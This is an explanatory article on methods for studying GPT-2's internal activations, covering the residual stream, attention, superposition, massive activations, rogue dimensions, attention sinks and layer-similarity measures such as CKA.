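# Methods for studying the internal computations of GPT-2 and similar language models

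## How GPT-2 turns text into internal activations

GPT-2 is a language model that OpenAI released in stages during 2019. Given some text, it computes a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. OpenAI trained it on about 40 gigabytes of web pages and published its weights, the numbers set during training, so anyone can run the model and record its activations, the intermediate numbers it computes when predicting from a particular text. Interpretability researchers try to work out from these numbers what a model represents and how it arrives at its output. They first tried many of their methods on GPT-2 small, the smallest version.

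### From text to a table of numbers

A tokenizer, a separate program, first splits the text into tokens. In *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, the paper that introduced GPT-2, Radford, Wu and colleagues built the tokenizer's vocabulary of 50,257 entries by starting with the 256 possible bytes and merging sequences that often occur together. The tokenizer can handle any string, because text can be split into single bytes if necessary. Common words get one token and rare words get several. A token includes any leading space, so "Hello" is token 15496 at the start of a text and 18435 after a space, an example from Hugging Face's *GPT-2* documentation page.

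GPT-2's tokenizer splits the prompt "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" into 14 tokens, one for each of the 13 words and one for the comma. An English speaker would continue the prompt with "Mary".

GPT-2 small looks up each token in an embedding matrix, which holds one row of 768 numbers per vocabulary entry. It then adds a second vector of 768 numbers that depends only on the token's position, from a learned table of 1,024 positions (the longest input it accepts). For the 14-token prompt, the result is an activation matrix with 14 rows and 768 columns. At this stage, each row depends only on its own token and position. The word "to" occurs twice in the prompt, sixth and last, and its two rows differ only by their position vectors. GPT-2 will compute its prediction from the last row, which so far contains no information about Mary or John.

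### What each layer adds

The matrix then passes through twelve layers. Each layer consists of an attention block followed by an MLP block, and each block adds its output to the matrix. The running sum at each position is a vector called the residual stream.

An attention block in GPT-2 small has 12 heads, and heads are the only parts of the model that move information from one row to another. Each head multiplies every row by three weight matrices to get a query, a key and a value, each 64 numbers long. To update row $i$, the head compares the query of row $i$ with the keys of row $i$ and all earlier rows, converts the resulting scores into attention weights $a_{ij}$ that sum to 1, and adds up the values in those proportions:

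$$\text{head}(x)_i = \sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}\, x_j W_V W_O, \qquad a_i = \text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{64}}\right)_{j \le i}$$

Here $W_V$ shrinks a row from 768 numbers to 64, and $W_O$ expands it back to 768. The restriction $j \le i$ means information flows only from left to right, so the row for "Mary" is the same whatever text follows it.

An MLP block works on each row separately. It multiplies the row by a weight matrix to get 3,072 numbers, applies a smooth function called GELU to each, and multiplies the result by a second matrix to return to 768 numbers. GELU barely changes large positive numbers and moves negative ones towards zero. Each of the 3,072 numbers it outputs is the activation of one neuron. A neuron has a fixed input pattern, which determines when it is active, and a fixed output vector, which it adds to the stream in proportion to its activation.

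Both blocks work from a normalised copy of the stream. Layer normalisation subtracts a row's mean $\mu$, divides by its standard deviation $\sigma$, and then rescales and shifts each coordinate by learned constants:

$$\text{LN}(z) = \frac{z-\mu}{\sigma} \odot \gamma + \beta$$

With $h_\ell$ for the matrix after layer $\ell$ and $h_0$ for the embeddings, the whole update is

$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \text{Attn}_\ell(\text{LN}(h_{\ell-1})), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \text{MLP}_\ell(\text{LN}(h'_\ell)).$$

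Since every step adds to the residual stream, its final value is a sum. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda et al., 2021) made this view standard and showed that the heads in a layer act independently, each adding its own term. In GPT-2 small, each row is the sum of one embedding term, 144 head terms, 12 MLP terms and some constants.

After layer 12, the model normalises once more and multiplies by the unembedding matrix, which turns each row into 50,257 logits, one score per vocabulary token. The softmax function converts the logits into probabilities. GPT-2 uses the same weights for its embedding and unembedding, so a token's input vector is also used to compute its logit. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) shows that, because the heads and MLPs add their outputs to the embedding, each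 logit is also a sum, with one contribution from each head, each MLP and the embedding. The final normalisation divides by $\sigma$, which depends on the whole row, so this split is exact only if one holds $\sigma$ fixed at its value in that run.

Baroni, Khara and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, used further training to remove layer normalisation, including its division step, from every GPT-2 model. According to the later conference version, *Small Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, the loss, a measure of prediction error, rose by only 0.03 in the largest model. The modified models are easier to analyse, but they differ slightly from the ones OpenAI released.

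GPT-2 small handles sentences like the one about Mary and John well. The *Transformer Lens Main Demo Notebook*, a tutorial for the interpretability library TransformerLens, uses a similar one, in which John and Mary have gone to the store and the text stops after "Mary gave a bottle of milk to". The logit for "John" is 4.276 higher than the logit for "Mary", which makes "John" about 72 times as probable. If the second "Mary" is changed to "John", the logit for "Mary" is 2.738 higher, which makes "Mary" about 15 times as probable. Both differences include an offset of about 1.3 in favour of "John" that is the same for every prompt and comes from passing the constant $\beta$ in the last normalisation through the unembedding.

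### How many numbers, and how software records them

For the 14-token prompt, GPT-2 small produces a 14 by 768 matrix at the embedding and another after each of its 12 layers. These 13 matrices contain 139,776 numbers in all. Within the layers, the MLP neurons produce another 516,096 activations, and the attention heads produce 144 tables of attention weights, each 14 by 14, with zeros wherever a token would attend to a later one.

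OpenAI trained GPT-2 in four sizes. Radford and colleagues' paper gives parameter counts that OpenAI later called wrong, which is why older papers call GPT-2 small the "117M" model. The table lists OpenAI's corrected counts.

| Model | Parameters | Layers | Width of the residual stream | Residual stream numbers for 14 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 124 million | 12 | 768 | 139,776 |
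| GPT-2 medium | 355 million | 24 | 1,024 | 358,400 |
| GPT-2 large | 774 million | 36 | 1,280 | 663,040 |
| GPT-2 XL | 1,558 million | 48 | 1,600 | 1,097,600 |

A user can retrieve these activations with a line or two of code. Hugging Face's library returns the 13 matrices if the user asks for "hidden states". TransformerLens places a hook point at each step of the computation. TransformerLens' *The Hook System* describes a hook point as a module that passes its input on unchanged unless the user attaches a function to it. That function can save, edit or replace the activation while the model runs. One command stores every activation from a run under a name such as "the residual stream after block 5", and another runs the model with chosen edits.

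By default, TransformerLens puts a start token in front of the text, so the example prompt gives 15 rows there, and the first row doesn't correspond to any word. The classic version of the library also changes the weights by default when it loads the model: it folds the constants of layer normalisation into neighbouring matrices and removes the mean from everything that a block adds to the stream. This changes the recorded activations but not the predictions. Two people who load GPT-2 in different libraries can therefore get different matrices from the same prompt, even if neither has made a mistake.

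### Similar models, and why GPT-2 is still in use

Most open language models since GPT-2 keep its basic structure of tokens, residual stream, attention, MLPs and unembedding, though the parts have changed. Pythia (a research family from the nonprofit EleutherAI), Llama (Meta), Gemma (Google) and Qwen (Alibaba) have no learned position vectors. They rotate queries and keys by an angle that depends on position, so the two rows for "to" in their embedding matrices would be identical. Pythia also computes attention and MLP in parallel from the same input, so its update equation has no middle step $h'_\ell$.

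Llama 2 replaced layer normalisation with a variant that doesn't subtract the mean, as Ferrando and colleagues note, and Llama models omit most of the constant bias terms. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) notes that in Llama 3 several heads share one set of keys and values, and that each MLP neuron's activation is the product of two numbers computed from the input. Gemma and Qwen differ from GPT-2 in similar ways. Methods that need only the residual stream can be applied to all of these models with little work, but methods that study single neurons or position vectors take more care to apply.

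Although far stronger models exist in 2026, researchers still study GPT-2 because it runs on a laptop in seconds, every internal value can be inspected, and new methods can be checked against a long record of earlier results. The *GPT2-Small* page on Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing features, hosts several ready-made decompositions of the model's activations, including two from OpenAI. GPT-2 also used to have better tooling than other models, but TransformerLens now loads more than 9,000 open models. It is still unclear how far findings from GPT-2 apply to other models. Rai, Zhou and colleagues (2024) note in *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* that if similar mechanisms do not recur across models, each new model needs its own large investigation.

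### Features, directions and superposition

To interpret a matrix of 139,776 numbers, researchers need a unit of meaning, which they usually call a feature. Rai and colleagues define a feature as a property of the input that people can understand and that the activations encode. They give the example of the token "dog", with features such as "animal", "pet" and "has four legs". Barez and colleagues use a stricter definition, in which a feature must predict the concept and must also affect the model's behaviour when someone changes it. A pattern that merely correlates with dogs would predict the concept, but changing it might not affect the model's behaviour.

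There is no good reason to expect a single one of the residual stream's 768 columns to represent "animal". Elhage and colleagues point out that one could rotate the whole space, adjust the weight matrices to match, and get a model with identical behaviour but entirely different columns. This argument doesn't apply to MLP neurons, because the GELU function acts on each neuron separately and a rotation would change the result.

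So researchers look for directions. A direction is an arrow in the 768-dimensional space, and an activation's strength along it is their dot product, found by multiplying matching coordinates and adding the results. In a two-dimensional example with the direction (0.6, 0.8), the activation (3, 4) has strength 1.8 + 3.2 = 5. The activation (4, −3) has strength 2.4 − 2.4 = 0, even though its first coordinate is larger than that of (3, 4).

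The linear representation hypothesis holds that models represent concepts as directions of this kind. If GPT-2 represented "this text is French" linearly, one dot product would measure how French a passage is, and adding the direction to the residual stream would shift the predictions towards French words. Barez and colleagues separate a strong version, in which every concept works this way and an activation is approximately a weighted sum of feature directions,

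$$h \approx \sum_i \alpha_i \phi_i,$$

from a weak version, in which only some do. The evidence favours the weak one. A model that placed the days of the week around a circle, for instance, would need two directions at once, and neither would mean anything much alone.

At most 768 directions in GPT-2 small can be at right angles to one another. According to the superposition hypothesis, models represent many more features than they have dimensions by letting the features' directions overlap. For example, three features can be represented in two dimensions by arrows 120 degrees apart. When only the first feature is present, the reading along its arrow is 1 and the reading along each of the others is −0.5, so ignoring negative readings gives the right answer. When all three are present, the arrows cancel and none of the features can be detected. Superposition therefore works only if features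 are rarely active together. The interference is much smaller in high dimensions, because two random directions in 768 dimensions typically overlap by about 0.04, compared with 0.5 in this example.

There is also reason to expect crowding in the residual stream, which has only 768 coordinates in GPT-2 small. Halfway through the model, 18,432 neurons have added their outputs to the stream, and another 18,432 in later layers will take their input from it.

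A polysemantic neuron responds to several seemingly unrelated things, such as fruit names and legal citations. Superposition would produce such neurons. In the triangle, for example, any single axis picks up at least two of the three features. But polysemantic neurons can also arise in other ways, and researchers still dispute whether superposition explains them in language models.

Features describe what a model represents. To explain how the model gets from one feature to the next, researchers look for circuits, which are subsets of the model's components and connections that carry out a particular behaviour. The standard small example is the induction circuit that Elhage and colleagues found in tiny transformers. Rai and colleagues illustrate it with a text that contains "Mr Dursley", split into the tokens "D", "urs" and "ley", and later breaks off after "Mr D". A head in an early layer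 stores in the row for "urs" that the previous token was "D". At the final "D", a head in a later layer matches that stored information, attends to "urs" and raises its logit. The circuit for the Mary and John prompt, which researchers at Redwood Research traced in GPT-2 small, involves many more heads.

### Present, used, understood

The claim that GPT-2 small "knows" which name occurs twice in the example prompt could mean any of three things, and each needs its own evidence.

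The weakest claim is that the information is present, meaning that some procedure can recover it from the activations. Without further detail, this is nearly trivial, because the embedding matrix already identifies every token and its position, and so contains every fact about the prompt before the first layer runs. The claim is more informative when it specifies where the information is and a simple method for reading it. For example, the last row of the embedding matrix does not contain the repeated name, because that row is identical for every 14-token prompt that ends in "to". If a simple classifier can find the name in the same row nine layers later, attention must have moved it there. However, Naseem (2026) warns in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Large Language Model Alignment* that a classifier's high accuracy does not show that the model's later computations depend on what the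 classifier found.

To show that a model uses an activation, researchers have to change it and observe the output. In a simple example, the TransformerLens tutorial sets the values of one first-layer head to zero while GPT-2 small processes a sentence about language processing. The loss rises from 3.999 to 5.453, which means that the correct next token becomes about four times less probable on average. GPT-2 small therefore relies on that head for this sentence, but the experiment doesn't show what the head does, and a single sentence is limited evidence.

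Understanding the computation is a much larger claim, because it requires an account of what the relevant parts compute and how their outputs combine. The account must be detailed enough to predict what the model does when the names are new, when there are three people in the store, or when one of the parts is disabled. Barez and colleagues point out that even an analysis with good causal support can correctly identify one pathway that contributes to a behaviour and miss others.

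## What the raw numbers in an activation matrix show

The simplest way to study an activation matrix is to plot it as a grid of colours. For a middle layer of GPT-2 small on the Mary and John prompt, the plot is almost blank because a few cells in the first row, the one for "When", hold enormous values. On any colour scale wide enough to include them, nearly everything else looks like zero. Li (2026), in *Transient Reserves, Sink Dampers, and the Failure of Eigenvalue Reasoning*, reports that these values are around 3,000 and always appear in columns 447, 378 and 138. Researchers call these values massive activations.

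The largest numbers in the matrix are almost the same whatever word comes first, so they carry little information about the prompt. GPT-2 small's prediction depends on the two names, but no one could pick out their effect on the matrix by eye.

### Why a column need not mean anything

Rotating the residual stream and adjusting the weights to match leaves GPT-2's behaviour unchanged, because its blocks multiply whole rows by weight matrices and never use one column by itself. Write the rotation as a matrix $R$ with $RR^\top = I$. Multiply every matrix that writes to the stream by $R$ on the right, and every matrix $W$ that takes input from the stream by $R^\top$ on the left. Each row $x$ becomes $xR$, and the next block computes

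$$(xR)(R^\top W) = xW,$$

exactly as before. Every query, key, neuron and logit keeps its value, although all 768 columns of the activation matrix now hold different numbers.

Layer normalisation complicates this a little, because it subtracts the mean over the columns and gives each column its own scale. But one can fold the scales into the next weight matrix and remove the mean from everything the blocks write, as TransformerLens does by default. Layer normalisation then only divides each row by a multiple of its length, which rotation doesn't change. GPT-2 small therefore has infinitely many versions that make the same predictions (up to rounding) with different activation matrices.

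Rotating the coordinate system of an activation matrix preserves the lengths of its rows and the angles between them, but can change the values in any column. Assigning a meaning to a particular column therefore requires some further reason to single it out.

### Training favours some columns anyway

If nothing in training singled out particular columns, each feature would point in an arbitrary direction and spread over all of them. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) tested this in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, using a model with 200 million parameters and 1,280 columns. In a typical layer, 20 to 60 columns reached values beyond 6, far out in the tails of the distribution, somewhere in a batch of about 131,000 tokens. They also measured the kurtosis of the model's rows, which is 3 for a bell curve and higher when a few extreme values dominate. It was far above 3. Randomly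 rotating the same rows lowered it to almost exactly 3, so the extreme values had been aligned with the columns, a property called having a privileged basis.

The extreme values remained when the team trained a model without the column-dependent parts of layer normalisation, which had seemed the likely cause because it is the only step that treats columns separately. The team also tested whether rounding errors were responsible by rotating a finished model, which barely changed its loss. New models trained with fixed random rotations between the residual stream and the blocks learned just as well. Their residual streams had a kurtosis of almost exactly 3, but the extreme values reappeared inside the blocks, where all the layers shared one set of coordinates. When every block had its own rotation, the extreme values almost disappeared there too.

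The most likely remaining cause was Adam, the training algorithm. Adam rescales the update to each weight separately, so its behaviour depends on the coordinates in which the software stores the weights. Elhage and colleagues did not test this directly, but a later post, *Adam Optimizer Causes Privileged Basis in Transformer*, tested it on a model with 12 million parameters. Training with plain gradient descent, which doesn't rescale updates this way, produced no privileged basis.

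Which columns become privileged during training seems to depend largely on chance. McClendon, Gallego-Feliciano and Saravanos (2026), in *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation*, compared three copies of Pythia-410m that differed only in their random seed. The largest activations were in columns 357, 130 and 966 in one copy, 110, 345 and 27 in another, and 424, 584 and 216 in the third. A privileged column is therefore a real feature of one trained model, but its number has no linguistic meaning.

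### Rows get longer with depth

Raw values are also hard to compare between layers. In GPT-2 XL, the length of a typical row grows by about 4.5% per layer between layers 5 and 41, which makes it nearly five times as long by layer 41. In GPT-2 small, the growth rate rises with depth. The row at the first position is an exception, since its length increases sharply within the first few layers.

Each block reads a normalised copy of the row, so the size of a contribution matters relative to the rest of the row, and this growth doesn't mean that later layers hold more information. By layer 41, a vector written at layer 5 and left unchanged has shrunk to about a fifth of its original share of the row. One proposed explanation for the growth is that a block can't easily erase earlier information, because that would require the row's original scale, which normalisation removes, but it can outweigh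 that information by writing something larger. The weights do seem to build in some of the growth. In layers 30 to 43 of GPT-2 XL, MLP blocks given random inputs of equal length produce outputs that grow from layer to layer at about the same rate as the row. It is still a guess that the growth serves to outweigh earlier information.

### Why unrelated words seem to point the same way

Since row lengths vary so much, researchers often compare rows by direction. The usual measure is cosine similarity, the dot product of two rows divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 for rows that point the same way and 0 for rows at right angles.

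Ethayarajh (2019), in *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?*, measured cosine similarity in GPT-2, BERT and ELMo. If the rows pointed evenly in all directions, randomly chosen words would have an average cosine near 0. Every layer of all three models was anisotropic, meaning that its rows favored some directions, and in GPT-2's last layer almost any two words pointed in nearly the same direction. Occurrences of the same word in different sentences also became less alike in higher layers. A summary for the Stanford AI Lab describes GPT-2's last layer as almost maximally context-specific, and suggests that the anisotropy may come from the way models take context into account.

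A single column can produce the same effect, however. Take two vectors with 767 independent coordinates, each with mean 0 and variance 1, and one further coordinate that equals 60 in both. The independent coordinates contribute about 0 to the dot product, and the shared one contributes $60^2 = 3{,}600$. The squared length of each vector is about $3{,}600 + 767 = 4{,}367$, so

$$\cos(u,v) \approx \frac{3{,}600}{4{,}367} \approx 0.82.$$

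The vectors look very similar because of one shared coordinate. They are unrelated in the other 767 of their 768 coordinates, and the cosine computed over those is about 0.

Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, showed that something close to this happens in GPT-2. A cosine is a sum with one term per column,

$$\cos(u,v) = \sum_{i=1}^{768} \frac{u_i v_i}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert},$$

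so they could work out how much each column contributed on average. They did this for 500,000 random pairs of tokens from Wikipedia. They then removed the columns that contributed most and checked how well the new cosines predicted the original ones, measured as the share of variance explained ($r^2$). The table gives their results for some of GPT-2's layers, with layer 0 as the embeddings.

| Layer | Average cosine | Share from the top column | Share from the top three | $r^2$ without the top column | $r^2$ without the top three |
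|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.484 | 5% | 16% | 0.999 | 0.996 |
| 1 | 0.626 | 32% | 64% | 0.985 | 0.888 |
| 6 | 0.485 | 35% | 74% | 0.853 | 0.684 |
| 9 | 0.466 | 36% | 71% | 0.921 | 0.490 |
| 11 | 0.640 | 28% | 81% | 0.967 | 0.352 |
| 12 | 0.885 | 76% | 97% | 0.819 | 0.232 |

In the last layer, three of the 768 columns account for 97% of the average cosine. Timkey and van Schijndel call such columns rogue dimensions. These three columns also largely determine which words appear similar, since the cosines computed without them explain only 23% of the variation in the original cosines (the $r^2$ value). A column with the same large value in every row would instead raise all the cosines equally, and the other columns would still determine which pairs were more alike. The exact figures for removing three columns may be wrong, because in every GPT-2 layer they match the paper's figures for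 removing five to three decimals, which looks like a copying error.

Euclidean distance, the straight-line distance between two rows, has the same problem. At layer 9, distances computed without the three columns that vary most explain 0.2% of the variation in the distances computed from all columns.

When Timkey and van Schijndel repeated Ethayarajh's measurements without the top five columns, the average cosine stayed below 0.25 in every layer of every model, and occurrences of the same word were consistently more alike than random words. GPT-2's last layer therefore still contained information that distinguished one word from another, but Ethayarajh's cosines didn't reflect it because they included the rogue columns.

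They also tested whether GPT-2's predictions depend on these columns by setting one column at a time to zero in each of the last four layers and measuring how much the next-token probabilities changed. In the final layer, zeroing the three columns that dominate the cosine had a negligible effect. However, they zeroed each column only in the normalised copy of the stream, after its value had already affected the normalisation. The test shows that these columns have little direct effect on the final prediction, but they could still matter earlier in the model.

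### Putting the columns on the same scale

Timkey and van Schijndel's remedy is standardisation. For each column, one computes the mean $\mu_i$ and standard deviation $\sigma_i$ over a large sample of text and replaces each value by

$$z_i = \frac{x_i - \mu_i}{\sigma_i}.$$

Subtracting the mean would be enough in the example above, where the large coordinate was always 60. If it were 60 in half the rows and −60 in the others, its mean would already be 0, and the cosine between two rows would be about 0.82 when their signs in that coordinate matched and about −0.82 when they differed. Dividing the coordinate by its standard deviation of 60 reduces it to 1 or −1, a scale similar to that of the other 767.

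To check whether this helps, Timkey and van Schijndel averaged each word's vectors over 200 to 500 sentences and compared the cosines with people's similarity ratings for word pairs. Standardisation brought GPT-2's cosines closer to the ratings, and the late layers then matched them about as well as the middle layers did. Subtracting the mean alone did not fix the final layer's cosines, because its rogue columns vary so much. The agreement with the ratings is evidence that the rows contain information about word meaning, but it can't show that GPT-2 uses that information.

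Standardisation also relies on the privileged basis. In a rotated GPT-2, the cosines would be the same, but the dominant directions would be spread over every column, so dividing each column by its standard deviation would do little. Another method, which doesn't depend on the columns, removes the directions along which the rows vary most. Timkey and van Schijndel found that this did not help in GPT-2's final layer, but it worked for whole sentences in a later study, *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings* (Parupudi, 2026).

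Parupudi compared 19 models and found that GPT-2 was the most extreme. One coordinate accounted for 41% of its variance, and two random sentences had an average cosine of 0.996. Measures that use only the rank order of the coordinates, or something similar, matched human labels much better than cosine did, with the best one leading by 0.148 in rank correlation. Removing the ten dominant directions cut that lead to 0.016, while removing ten random directions did not reduce it. Newer models such as Qwen2.5-7B have the same problem to a lesser degree, but most models trained specifically to compare sentences do not. The same few columns can also dominate scores that compare whole layers.

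### Where the largest values come from

Timkey and van Schijndel noticed that rogue columns respond strongly to full stops and to the first token. In layers 2 to 11 of GPT-2, pairs of tokens in first position had an average cosine similarity above 0.99. *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel, 2026) traces the large values at that position to their cause and shows how they affect attention.

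An attention sink is a token that receives a lot of attention regardless of its content. In GPT-2 small, the sink is the first token. Ran-Milo and colleagues ran the model on 300 texts of 40 tokens each, drawn equally from film reviews, maths problems and computer code. In layers 4 to 11, tokens in the second half of a text gave the first token 56.3% of their attention on average.

The explanation starts with the constants, or biases, that GPT-2 adds to its queries and keys. If $x_i$ and $x_j$ are the normalised rows at two positions, the attention score from $i$ to $j$ (before scaling) is

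$$(x_iW_Q + b_Q)\cdot(x_jW_K + b_K) = x_iW_Q\cdot x_jW_K + x_iW_Q\cdot b_K + b_Q\cdot x_jW_K + b_Q\cdot b_K.$$

The second and fourth terms are the same for every $j$, so they cancel in the softmax. The first term compares the two rows. The third term, $b_Q\cdot x_jW_K$, depends only on the token receiving attention, so it raises or lowers that token's score by the same amount for every later token. In most heads of the deeper layers, this term is exceptionally large for the first token.

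GPT-2 small attends strongly to the first token because of how several parts of the model interact. The model adds the position vector for position 1 to the first token's embedding. The first layer's MLP turns the result into a vector with huge values in columns 138, 378 and 447, each more than 15 standard deviations from the average. The residual stream carries these values forward. In later layers, the query biases and key weights give those columns unusually large weight, which makes the query-key product for the first token large.

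Ran-Milo and colleagues tested this account by changing one part of the model at a time. The table gives the average attention to the first token after each change.

| Change to GPT-2 small | Attention to the first token |
|---|---|
| None | 0.563 |
| Replace the first position vector with the second | 0.017 |
| Swap the MLP-processed position signals of tokens 1 and 2 | 0.035 |
| Remove all position vectors | 0.099 |
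| Set the query biases to zero | 0.251 |
| Skip all MLP blocks | 0.283 |
| Zero the key weights for columns 138, 378 and 447 | 0.367 |
| Swap the raw position vectors in the first MLP's output | 0.557 |
| Zero the first token's word embedding | 0.561 |
| Zero the key weights for three random columns | 0.563 |

Replacing the first position vector almost eliminates the sink, while erasing the word has no real effect. The two swaps show that later layers respond to the MLP's output from the position vector, and hardly at all to the raw vector. Other parts of the model must also contribute, because much of the sink remains when the query biases or the three columns of key weights are set to zero. Skipping every MLP block is also a drastic change that could reduce the sink for unrelated reasons.

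In the Mary and John prompt, the very large numbers in the row for "When" mark the start of the text. If TransformerLens puts its start token in front, these numbers appear in that token's row instead. Likewise, a head attending strongly to "When" is not evidence that the word matters for the prediction.

### Whether models need massive activations

After training, GPT-2 small depends heavily on these values. *Basic Facts about Language Model Internals*, a report from the AI safety company Conjecture, noted that setting the outlier columns to zero has a large effect on the loss. Li replaced all three columns with zero or a typical value after every block, and GPT-2's loss rose from 3.8 to 8.3, which makes the correct next token about 90 times less probable on average. Doing the same to random columns raised the loss by at most 0.18. Li used only eight texts, but the difference is very large.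 Li's result doesn't contradict Timkey and van Schijndel's, because they removed single columns at the end of the model and left the normalisation unchanged.

More surprisingly, Li's change left the sink in place, with attention to the first token going from 0.547 to 0.550. In Llama-3-8B, the equivalent change reduced it from 0.675 to 0.049. The GPT-2 result seems to conflict with that of Ran-Milo and colleagues, who weakened the sink by zeroing the key weights for the same columns. Normalisation may explain the difference, though neither paper tests this. A value of 3,000 makes the rest of its row tiny after normalisation, so zeroing the key weights for the giant columns leaves little to attract attention. Removing the giant values themselves returns the rest of the row to a normal size, and it may then attract attention instead.

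Other experiments suggest that a model trained differently could work without massive activations. Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, trained versions of a Llama-style model with 7 billion parameters from scratch. In the standard version, the largest activation was 3,818. Adding a second normalisation step at the end of each block reduced it to 520, and perplexity, a measure of prediction error, improved slightly from 10.1 to 9.8. Replacing normalisation with a function that squashes each number separately reduced the largest activation to 153, with a perplexity of 10.0. Both modified versions still had strong attention sinks, so sinks don't require massive activations.

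Vemula (2026) argues in *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust* that massive activations do serve a function. Vemula split the residual stream into a scratch stream, which blocks could overwrite, and a protected stream that alone determined the output. Models with 160 million and 290 million parameters still developed massive activations in the protected stream, though these were smaller than usual and more concentrated on the first token. This suggests that massive activations don't arise only because a single stream has to both hold scratch work and determine the output. The result shows that training tends to produce them even in a new design, but not that a model needs them. In the same experiments, normalising queries and keys reduced the outliers about as much as splitting the stream did and removed their concentration on the first token, with nearly the same perplexity.

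The size of the values depends partly on weight decay, a training setting that shrinks every weight slightly at each step. When Sun and colleagues turned it off, the largest activation rose from 3,818 to 12,275, and perplexity got slightly worse. McClendon and colleagues found that the peak size varies roughly with the inverse square root of weight decay, so quadrupling weight decay would make massive activations about half as large.

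## Comparing one layer with another

If the activation matrices after two layers of GPT-2 small hold much the same information, a researcher might study one and skip the other, or suspect that the layer between them does very little. The simplest comparison is the cosine similarity between a token's row after layer 6 and its row after layer 7.

That cosine is usually high because a layer only adds an update $u$ to the row $h$. If $u$ is $r$ times as long as $h$ and at right angles to it, then

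$$\cos(h, h+u) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{1+r^2}}.$$

A high cosine between neighbouring layers reveals very little about what the second layer did. If a layer adds an update at right angles to the row, the cosine between the old row and the new one is 0.98 when the update is a fifth as long as the row, and still 0.89 when it is half as long. A random update of the same length would give about the same cosine, since a random direction in 768 dimensions is almost at right angles to any given row. After six updates, each a fifth as long as the current row and at right angles to everything before it, the cosine between the first row and the last is 0.89.

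Looking at the updates themselves is more informative. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (Csordás, Manning and Potts, 2025) measured them in Llama 3.1 70B while it processed maths problems. The length of the updates relative to the row stayed fairly steady through the first half of the model, shrank sharply around the middle and grew again in the last few layers. In much of the first half, the updates pointed partly against the existing row, which suggests erasing, while in the second half they mostly strengthened what was already there. Direction is a rough guide to what an update does, because an update that erases one feature and writes another looks the same as one that only erases.

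### Canonical correlation and CKA

Cosine similarity works only if both matrices use the same coordinates. It can't compare GPT-2 with another model, and it misses cases where a later layer holds the same information along different directions. In these cases, researchers compare whole matrices. Let $X$ and $Y$ be the activation matrices of two layers for the same $n$ tokens, with the mean of each column subtracted.

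Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) finds the weighted sum of $X$'s columns and the weighted sum of $Y$'s columns that correlate most strongly across the tokens. It then finds further pairs, each uncorrelated with the earlier ones, and averages the correlations to give a score. Rotating, stretching or shearing either matrix leaves the score unchanged, as long as the change is invertible. This invariance seems reasonable, since the next weight matrix could undo any such change.

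But Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues proved in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (2019) that any measure with this property gives the same score to all full-rank matrices with at least as many columns as tokens, because an invertible map can turn any such matrix into any other. With 14 tokens and 768 columns, CCA would rate almost any two matrices as identical. SVCCA, a variant of CCA, reduces the problem by first discarding directions with little variance.

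Kornblith and colleagues proposed centred kernel alignment (CKA) instead. Its linear version is

$$\text{CKA}(X,Y) = \frac{\lVert Y^\top X\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^\top X\rVert_F\,\lVert Y^\top Y\rVert_F},$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. There is an easier way to think about it. For each layer, make an $n$ by $n$ table of the dot products between every pair of tokens, then take the cosine between the two tables as if each were one long vector. CKA is 1 if the tokens stand in the same relations to one another in both layers. Rotating a matrix or multiplying all of it by one number has no effect, but stretching some directions more than others does.

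Suppose four tokens have the rows (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1) in one layer, and the next layer multiplies the first column by 10. Then $X^\top X$ has 2 and 2 on its diagonal, $Y^\top Y$ has 200 and 2, and $Y^\top X$ has 20 and 2, with zeros elsewhere:

$$\text{CKA} = \frac{20^2+2^2}{\sqrt{2^2+2^2}\,\sqrt{200^2+2^2}} \approx 0.71.$$

The three measures disagree even on this tiny example.

| Second layer | Average cosine of matching rows | CCA | CKA |
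|---|---|---|---|
| Identical to the first | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Rotated by 90 degrees and tripled | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| First column multiplied by 10 | 1 | 1 | 0.71 |

### How a few tokens can decide the score

CKA is also unreliable on short prompts. For two matrices of independent random numbers, each with $n$ rows (one per token) and 768 columns, it is about $768/(768+n)$. That is 0.07 for 10,000 tokens but 0.98 for 14, so a CKA of 0.98 on the Mary and John prompt would not be evidence that two layers are similar. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) describes an unbiased version that stays near zero when two matrices are no more similar than chance would predict.

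Outliers are a separate problem, and more tokens don't cure it. Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, worked out what happens when two sets of activations are identical except that one point $\hat{x}$ has moved very far away in the second set. As the distance grows,

$$\text{CKA} \to \frac{1}{n-1}\cdot\frac{\lVert \hat{x}\rVert^2}{\text{mean of }\lVert x\rVert^2}\cdot\sqrt{d},$$

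where $d$ estimates how many dimensions the data effectively fill. With 10,000 points, a typical $\hat{x}$ and $d = 100$, the limit is 0.001, although 9,999 of the points haven't moved.

Davari and colleagues also tried this on a network that classifies images. Shifting all the images of one class, in a direction that kept the classes separate, drove CKA towards 0, yet a single linear classifier still sorted both versions with over 90% accuracy. They then retrained a network to produce chosen patterns of CKA scores between its layers, including one shaped like a Christmas tree. Accuracy fell only from 85.9% to between 85.3% and 85.7%. They accept that some of these distortions may be rare in practice, and they recommend using several measures rather than abandoning CKA.

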